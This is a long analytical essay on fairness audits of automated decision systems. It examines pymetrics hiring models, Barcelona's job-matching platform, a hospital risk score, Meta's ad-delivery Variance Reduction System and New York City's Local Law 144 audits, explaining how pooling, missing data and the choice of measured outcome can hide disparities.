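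Grouping similar jobs also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. In sales, only 2 of 64 did. An employer that relied on the vendor's overall figure would not know whether its own positions showed adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested the combinations of race and sex that the Northeastern audit had left out. When they tested by sex alone, only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. But 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.43%. Together, these applications from Black women and Black men totalled 59,930, about 20,000 more than the test by race alone had identified.

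Some of that increase may come from the method. The test compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and that rate will usually be higher among eight groups than among four. The researchers concluded that the disparities mainly followed race, whatever the applicant's sex, so this is not a case of fairness gerrymandering.

### How much could be chance or missing data

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some apparent disparities by chance. If every model treated Black applicants and the comparison group alike, a cutoff of z = 1.96 would still flag about 2.5% of 772 positions, or 19, for disparities against Black applicants. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of these.

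Bommasani and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit:

limit for the k-th smallest = 0.05 × k / (number of tests)

With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and about 0.0065 for the 100th smallest. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. On average, at most about 5% of the significant results will be false alarms, which would be roughly four of the 82 positions.

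Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers think this higher figure may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can investigate one suspicious employer without testing all the others.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of chance. In a position with few applicants, the highest group's selection rate may be partly due to chance, and comparing the other groups with it makes their ratios look worse. Even White applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, had an average ratio of 0.96 across positions rather than 1.0. But this effect can't explain much of the result, since White applicants faced adverse impact in only four positions after the correction.

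Missing data is a more serious limitation. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. As a result, they could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

They expect their totals to be too low, because some affected people and positions are missing from the count. They are probably right about the number of applications affected, but the 10.62% rate could be too high or too low, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that did not, and people who answered may differ from those who declined. In 2020 pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, a much higher share than in these records.

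### Why a model could pass in testing and fail in use

A model could pass the company's test on past players and then fail among real applicants. Suppose it recommends 80% of people who play quickly and 40% of those who play slowly. In the test set, half of the players in each racial group are quick, so the model recommends 60% of every group. Among the applicants for one job, 60% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants are quick. The model now recommends 64% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The groups could differ in speed if, for example, the employer recruited them from different places, or if more of one group played on phones, since people play some of the games differently on a phone than on a computer.

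Re-testing on real applicants should catch this if it is done separately for each position. According to Wilson and colleagues, who quote pymetrics' written procedure, staff were required to do this for every combination of position and location. Each time, they were to select the relevant data, leave out any group that made up less than 2% of it, calculate the ratios, and test them for significance. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) also promised "frequent checks" on real applicants after deployment.

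Nobody outside the company has published what those checks found. Staff may have tested some positions too late or lacked data on race, or they may have replaced models that failed. Some clients also had customised models, which the Northeastern audit did not cover. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's (2026) request for comment.

The records are strong evidence that a narrow analysis can miss large disparities, because the pooled and per-position results come from the same decisions. They are not evidence that pymetrics gamed the audit, since a company with something to hide would probably not have given its records to researchers whose findings it could not veto. The results also do not show whether the audit changed the company's behaviour, because the paper reports all four years together, even though the records start more than a year before the audit. Comparing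 models that pymetrics built before and after summer 2020 would be a first step, though the job market and other things also changed that year.

Adverse impact also doesn't prove that the models were unlawful or useless. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller disparity. They also didn't know whom the employers hired.

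The researchers worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data or to ask applicants about race, since a vendor that collects no data on race can't fail a test like this one.

### Rejection by many employers

An audit of one position can't show what happens to a person who applies for several. When many employers use the same vendor, a person whose style of play does not suit its models may be rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection.

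Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each application had failed independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of these people would have failed all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and found more systemic rejection than it predicted at every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) failed at all of them. 84% of all applicants applied only once.

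Part of the explanation is that different companies sometimes used the same model, which gave the same person the same score at each company. The researchers found 42 such models. More often, the companies used different models that worked from the same stored game results.

To check whether independence was a realistic baseline, the researchers applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed their applicants to be equally appealing to employers, whereas real applicants vary in ability. A weak candidate is likely to be rejected by several companies even if each uses a different vendor. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect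 of real differences between applicants.

A simulation better shows whether anyone was rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants with 495 models, and at least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions connected to their own by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

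This harm can affect people of any race. An audit that compares groups might miss it, even if it tested every position separately, because the auditor has to follow the same person across employers to detect it.

### Barcelona's public employment agency

pymetrics' records cover only one step of hiring. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, the main disparities appeared in steps that combined software with human judgement. *Applied and Filtered*, by Gemma Galdón-Clavell, analyses about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022.

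When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst turns its requirements into filters and keywords and enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform that searches the candidate database and ranks the results. The analyst then reviews the profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of which filters they use. The agency also does not know how the platform ranks people, and the vendor did not tell the auditors.

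The similar shares of women among registered candidates and among those hired work out to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting rates were less even:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
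| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women therefore did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time work, but worse for better-paid and full-time work. Before shortlisting, the agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Comparing shortlisting rates would not reveal this disparity, because it concerns which jobs people are considered for.

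The cause is unclear. The data don't include skills or work experience, so nobody can check whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance. Education may explain part of the gap. Most groups with higher education had shortlisting rates about 40% below those of high school graduates, perhaps because employers with entry-level vacancies considered the more educated candidates overqualified. Women made up about 60% of candidates with degrees but only 37% of those with a secondary certificate, so a rule against overqualified candidates would exclude more women than men even if analysts ignored sex.

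The data have other gaps. Sex is missing from 24.0% of records, and nobody aged 55 or over appears, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. The three ratios below 0.8 are close to the threshold, and the significance tests may overstate their certainty because the same person can appear in many pairings. Non-binary candidates had a much lower ratio of 0.295, but from only 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlisting.

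The evidence for equality in hiring is also weak. The agency does not systematically collect employers' final decisions, and the paper does not give the number of hires. Women made up 51.5% of registrations and 49.8% of hires, a difference that would be statistically significant only with more than about 3,300 hires. With fewer, the lack of a significant difference is little evidence that men and women were treated equally.

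### Would a New York-style audit have passed the agency?

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to aggregate results, like the audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools, would have found the system non-discriminatory. That holds if the audit compares registrations with hires. But the platform is meant to help produce shortlists, so an audit could reasonably measure shortlisting instead.

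In that case the result of an audit depends on the year. *Applied and Filtered* reports that men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017, when the overall rate was about 18%. If women made up 51.5% of candidates that year, this implies rates of about 14.9% for women and 21.4% for men, a ratio of 0.70. An ordinary comparison of men and women, with no breakdown by salary or age, would have flagged this gap. By 2022 the gap was at most 1.3 points and the overall rate about 9%, which implies a ratio of about 0.87, so the system would have passed an audit that year.

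Part of the improvement came from everyone's chances falling, which tends to shrink a gap measured in percentage points. If the ratio had stayed at 0.70, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.2 points. The actual gap was smaller, so women's position relative to men's did improve, though the data don't show why.

The claim that a simple audit would have missed everything is therefore too strong. The breakdowns by salary and working hours still show which kinds of job have the disparity, which an overall ratio can't do. Galdón-Clavell has an interest in the conclusion, because she works at Eticas, an auditing company, and recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers. The audit was part of a research project funded by the European Union. Her interest doesn't make her figures wrong, but it is a reason to check the comparison with New York.

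### A health score that predicted the wrong outcome

Breaking results down by job, salary or subgroup does not help if the audit measures the wrong outcome. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more frequent contact with nurses. The score was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but the vendor had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

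The score was fair by that measure. It was roughly calibrated for both groups, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one costs $8,000 a year and the other costs $6,200 because he sees doctors less often. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score and may leave him out of the programme. An auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find no error for either patient, and repeating the comparison for every age group and hospital would not reveal the disparity.

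Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity because they also had records of the patients' diagnoses and test results. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had selected equally ill patients from both groups, the proportion of automatic qualifiers who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

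The researchers told the vendor, which confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with them on a replacement. A score that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the disparity in illness by 84%. The main remedy was to change what the model predicted, which the vendor could do with data it already had.

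## A field test of the fairness metrics agreed for Meta's ad delivery

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a legal settlement that set a fairness measure for housing ads, and it built a system to meet that measure. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the system and compared who saw them and what they cost. Nobody outside pymetrics could run a similar test by switching off its bias checks and seeing how the same applicants would have fared.

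### How neutral targeting led to skewed audiences

Meta uses automatic auctions to decide which users see an ad, out of those the advertiser has made eligible. It holds one each time a user is about to reach an ad slot. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking, and also considers the ad's quality. If the software predicts that men are more likely than women to click on an ad, the ad will win more auctions for men, even if the advertiser aimed it at everyone.

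In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran housing ads in North Carolina with identical targeting. The share of each ad's audience that was Black ranged from as low as 51% to over 72%. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) advertised delivery jobs at Domino's and Instacart, which have similar requirements but different proportions of male and female workers. The gender balance of the two ads' audiences differed significantly on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

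Meta had already restricted how advertisers could target housing, job and credit ads under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, but those restrictions did not address ad delivery. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging intentional discrimination and discriminatory effects, and the two sides settled the same day. Meta denied liability, paid a penalty of $115,054 and promised to build a system later named the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

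The lawsuit alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the new system had to cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, and only in housing ads. Meta volunteered to extend it to employment and credit ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Meta later added age.

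### What the settlement measures

Each showing of an ad is an impression. For every housing ad, Meta calculates each group's share of the impressions and compares it with the group's share of the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad in the past 30 days. The settlement's term for the difference is variance, which is unrelated to the statistical term:

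variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

An ad might have these shares:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 15% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Impressions of this ad | 25% | 20% | 42% | 13% |

The differences are 10, 0, 8 and 2 percentage points. The variance is half their sum, or 10%, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. This ad just meets the settlement's looser limit of 10% but fails the stricter limit of 5%.

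Meta does not have to meet these limits for every ad. For example, it had to keep 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions within the 10% limit for race, and 91.7% within the 10% limit for sex.

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses a common method that combines a person's surname and ZIP code with census statistics to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta assigns the person to a group if the probability for that group is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

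The settlement weights each user in the eligible audience by the number of ads they saw in the past 30 days. If half of the eligible users are women but women saw 60% of the ads in that period, an ad has zero variance when women get 60% of its impressions. In their technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's engineers defend the eligible audience as a reasonable baseline because Meta already restricts discriminatory targeting and its ranking algorithms don't affect who is eligible.

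### How the system changes who sees an ad

The system works in these steps:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as housing, employment or credit, which turns VRS on.
2. As the ad runs, Meta counts its impressions in batches and updates the variance for sex and race.
3. When the ad is about to enter an auction for a particular user, two models, one for sex and one for race, each predict whether showing it to this user would reduce the variance. They use a summary of the user's activity on the platform that excludes recorded sex and race.
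4. If both models favour showing the ad, the system raises its bid. If they disagree or both oppose it, the system leaves the bid alone or, in a second version, lowers it.
5. The auction goes ahead, and Meta adds any new impression to the next batch.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly.

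Meta compared the two versions in a two-week experiment on live ads. Raising bids alone reduced the share of ads that missed the 10% limit by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The second version, which also lowered bids to hold ads back from overserved groups, reduced it by 76% and 54%. According to Imana and colleagues, this is the kind Meta uses. Timmaraju and colleagues present results for this fairness measure, but not for how many people saw each ad or what it cost. A team judged on variance alone would have reason to prefer the second version even if fewer people saw the ads.

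### Ways to comply without widening access

Imana and colleagues found that Meta could comply with the settlement without showing housing ads to more people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, because the measure counts impressions rather than people. Meta could also reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the overrepresented group, since the settlement doesn't stop total impressions from falling.

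The targets also count each ad equally, however many impressions it gets. To see how much this could matter, the researchers took about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions, and assumed that housing ads vary similarly in size. The targets allow Meta to leave 19% of larger housing ads outside the 10% limit for race. If Meta left out a random 19% of the sampled ads, about 19% of impressions would fall outside the limit, compared with 78.9% if it left out the largest 19%.

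There is no evidence that Meta did this. In the compliance figures below, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than the full set did, but that is weak evidence about ads with a million impressions.

The settlement tests sex and race separately, which also makes fairness gerrymandering possible. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the evaluation and published by the non-profit Upturn, lists this among the system's gaps.

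### Running the same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues had no special access to Meta's systems, so they bought ads as any customer could and turned VRS on by labelling an ad as housing. They could not run a real housing ad without the label, because Meta might have rejected it, so they used ads for other things. They expected Meta to show one ad, for a hair product, mostly to Black women and another, for golf, mostly to White men. Two more ads were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product.

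The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some media markets and White voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from their location.

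Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers ran the labelled and unlabelled copies on separate audiences so they would not bid against each other. With six ads, two attributes (race and sex) and three repetitions, they had 36 pairs.

VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less reduction because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

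The researchers did not know Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS. This is somewhat circular, because it guarantees that those ads average close to the baseline. But a separate estimate, based on how many people in each group Meta could match to an account, gave nearly the same shares. The result is also more convincing because the researchers measured the gap using race as listed in voter records, and Meta's system reduced it using estimated race.

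### Fewer people reached, at a higher cost

With VRS on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because spreading a fixed $20 over 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by 10.9%.

A fall in total reach can still leave the underserved group better off. Suppose it costs $10 to reach 1,000 people in group X and $20 to reach 1,000 in group Y. With $20, an ad might reach 1,500 people from X and 250 from Y. If it reached equal numbers for the same money, it would reach about 667 from each. Total reach would fall by 24%, but 417 more people from Y would see the ad.

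In the one case that Imana and colleagues break down by group, the hair product ad, underserved groups mostly did not gain in this way. They ran six pairs of the ad, three to measure race and three to measure gender. In four of the six, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. Most of the improvement in variance for this ad therefore came from levelling down.

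But the hair product ad underserved White people and men, so the result doesn't show whether Black people would see more or fewer of the housing ads that Meta had been showing mainly to White people. The golf ad would be a closer comparison, and others could check it because the researchers have published their data.

This is fairly strong evidence that improving an audited measure can make other outcomes worse. The two copies of each ad had the same content, budget and type of audience, so the comparison is much cleaner than a before-and-after test of a company's product. The cause and size of the effect are less certain. The housing label may do more than turn on VRS, since Meta says it also removes inputs related to protected characteristics from the models that deliver such ads. Some of the extra cost could therefore come from less accurate predictions of who will click. The copies also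 faced different competition from other advertisers, and small one-day campaigns in one state may not be typical.

What got worse was reach and cost. The researchers did not measure disparities by disability, religion or any other characteristic outside the settlement.

### A cheaper way to meet the same goal

As a simple alternative to VRS, the researchers then divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people from each group at a lower cost.

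Advertisers could not easily split their budgets by gender or race themselves, because Meta does not let them target housing ads by gender and most don't know the race of the people they are trying to reach. But Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. The paper reports reach and cost for this comparison, but not variance, and it cautions that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. Even so, the results suggest that the losses came from how Meta chose to meet the measure and that fairness did not require them.

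### Weaker results where nobody set a target

In another experiment, the researchers ran the hair product ad on three audiences with an employment label and with a credit label. Meta says it uses VRS for both types of ad, but the settlement sets no targets for either.

| Label on the hair product ad | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
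| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible share was 42%. Variance stayed above 10% for both the employment and credit versions, so neither would have met the limit for housing ads.

This result supports the claim that companies improve what is audited more than what is not. It is more direct evidence than the face analysis tests because the ad stayed the same and only its label changed. However, the test used only one ad. Meta had also launched the system for employment and credit ads in October 2023, nine months after housing ads, so the system may have been less developed for those categories.

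The experiment does not show that the settlement drew Meta's effort away from employment and credit ads. Meta built the system because of the settlement, and the slightly lower shares in the middle row suggest that the work on housing ads may have helped the other ads a little. In the incentive model's terms, the tasks may have helped each other while the audited task still improved far more.

### The compliance reports and the end of the settlement

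An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Measure | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
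| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same figures. It also tested the calculation on artificial data and found the results sensitive to the 50% cutoff for estimating race, though it considered that cutoff reasonable. It did not run its own ads, and Imana and colleagues note that it received no information about costs. Guidehouse and the researchers agree that Meta reduced variance. The settlement required Guidehouse to verify only this reduction, so its reports could not reveal the loss of reach.

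Meta's public case relies on the same checks. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, reported that the reviewer had verified compliance, and he called the expansion to employment and credit ads another important step. He acknowledged that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but wrote that Meta could not wait for consensus before acting.

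The settlement had a term of four years, and the Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, last updated in November 2025, shows no extension. Unless the parties agreed to one later, the settlement has expired and no longer requires Meta to run VRS or report on it. Repeating the paired test now would show whether Meta has kept variance low in housing ads without a target to meet.

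## Published audits under New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, any employer that relies heavily on software to screen people for jobs in the city must publish the results of a fairness audit. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of noncompliant use is a separate violation. These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor, though a vendor may arrange an audit for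 its customers to use.

### What an auditor must calculate

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculations. For tools that select candidates or sort them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For tools that score candidates, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

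The auditor calculates 23 ratios, one for each of the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The 2020 audit of pymetrics left those combinations out. The auditor must also report how many people it could not classify.

In one of the department's worked examples, the disparity is larger between combinations of sex and race or ethnicity than between men and women overall. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But only 25% of Asian women do, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. These last two rates are based on just 12 women and 16 men, and the rules don't require a test of statistical significance.

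The employer in this example could keep using the tool. The department explained in a June 2023 FAQ that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### What an auditor can leave out

The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability or other characteristics. Auditors do not have to report results for each job or check whether the tool predicts job performance. The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer does not need an audit of software it uses to search a résumé bank and decide whom to invite to apply.

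An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's other worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, three of the 14 combinations are below that threshold. One of them, Native American women, has the example's only ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. If the auditor left out the ratios for these three combinations, the summary would show none below 0.8.

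Caution is reasonable here because the numbers are small. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the exclusion depends on a group's share of the data, whatever the group's size. In a pool of 500,000 applications, an auditor could leave out a group of 9,000 people, which is large enough to measure a gap precisely. The summary must still give the excluded group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

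### How pooling and the median can hide a gap

Several employers can share one audit based on their combined records, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the shared audit if it contributed records or has never used the tool.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of an employer's 500 Black applicants and 50% of its 500 White applicants. The employer's impact ratio is 0.6. The employer then adds these records to a pool of 99,000 others, split equally between the two groups, in which the tool selected half of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.996, and the employer can post it. Pooling also hid disparities between real applicants in pymetrics' records.

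The median causes a different problem, because few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Two groups can score above the median at similar rates while one has far more people near the top. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then have a disparity that the published ratio misses. Conversely, an employer that uses a tool only to reject the lowest 5% of scores might reject both groups at similar rates despite a large gap at the median.

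### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, which contained 116 audits in all because many reports covered more than one tool or job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit among these.

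| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool | 86% |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, so if the law had covered only sex, these audits would have shown no tool failing the four-fifths rule. Chance probably explains some of the low ratios, since the racial categories and combinations are smaller and more numerous than the sex categories. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

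The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so no ratio can exceed 1. More than half of the audits broke this rule, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Dividing by a lower rate makes every other group's ratio look better.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the rules allow employers to pool data, but a JetBlue applicant can't learn from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

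Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The department sets no standards for test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores do not measure how the tool treats anyone. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

### How much missing data matters

The department forbids auditors to infer race or sex, so they can't estimate race from surnames as Meta does. The calculations exclude people who don't state their race or sex, and in several audits these people far outnumbered those who did.

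Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that x other applicants did not state their race. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

For example, suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of the applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The reported ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, assuming the other group's rate stays the same.

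In the published audits that gave the number of unclassified applicants, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that these applicants all belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all. When the researchers instead assumed that unclassified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. These figures show how little a published ratio proves when it leaves out many people, but they don't estimate how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

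Auditors have to report how many applicants they could not classify, but not how many of those applicants the tool selected. Requiring the second figure would be a small change to the rules, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing it. If the tool in the example selected 25 of the 50 unclassified applicants, knowing that would narrow the possible range to between 0.72 and 1.12.

### Did the audited measures improve?

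Although the law requires yearly audits, the published reports can't show whether employers improve the measures they have to publish. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit, and others mixed old and new records. The reports often omitted the tool's version number, so a change in a ratio could come from a new model, different applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers also overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

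Almost every audit covered only the required categories, so the reports also don't show whether vendors neglected age or disability while working on race and sex.

### The claim that 96% of audits passed

*Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, gives a much more favourable figure. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios.

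Wright and colleagues counted nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, so about 98% of the ratios met the threshold. They also write that 96% of published audit reports included ratios above 0.8, but that can't be a share of reports, because a single failure would have lowered the pass rate to 92% of the 13 reports or 94% of the original 18. Gerchick and colleagues repeat the 96% figure but correctly describe it as a share of ratios.

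Each audit contains many ratios, so a 98% pass rate for ratios is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' finding that 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios each would have at least one. This is only a rough guide because low ratios tend to cluster in the same audits. Gerchick and colleagues' sample was also larger and ran a year later.

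Wright and colleagues add that the reports omitted about 20% of impact ratios under the 2% exclusion. Most of these were for Indigenous groups.

### Why published audits are not a fair sample

An employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore appears to be exempt. Two employers using the same tool can have different audit obligations.

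The students' search could not measure how many employers broke the law, because a missing report has several possible explanations. An employer with no report on its website might not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing report is lawful. They contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

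Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. The law sets no pass mark, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. A lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 a year for one violation a day.

There is some evidence that employers withhold audit results. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other practitioners. Wright and colleagues report from the same interviews that several audit providers had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some interviewees believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below the rule's 0.8 threshold from its website, though it may have stopped using the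 tool.

Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 80% of the employers with good results publish them and 10% of those with bad results do, the public sees 45 audits, 89% of them with good results. Someone who saw only the published audits would think bad results were rare, although half of the tools had them.

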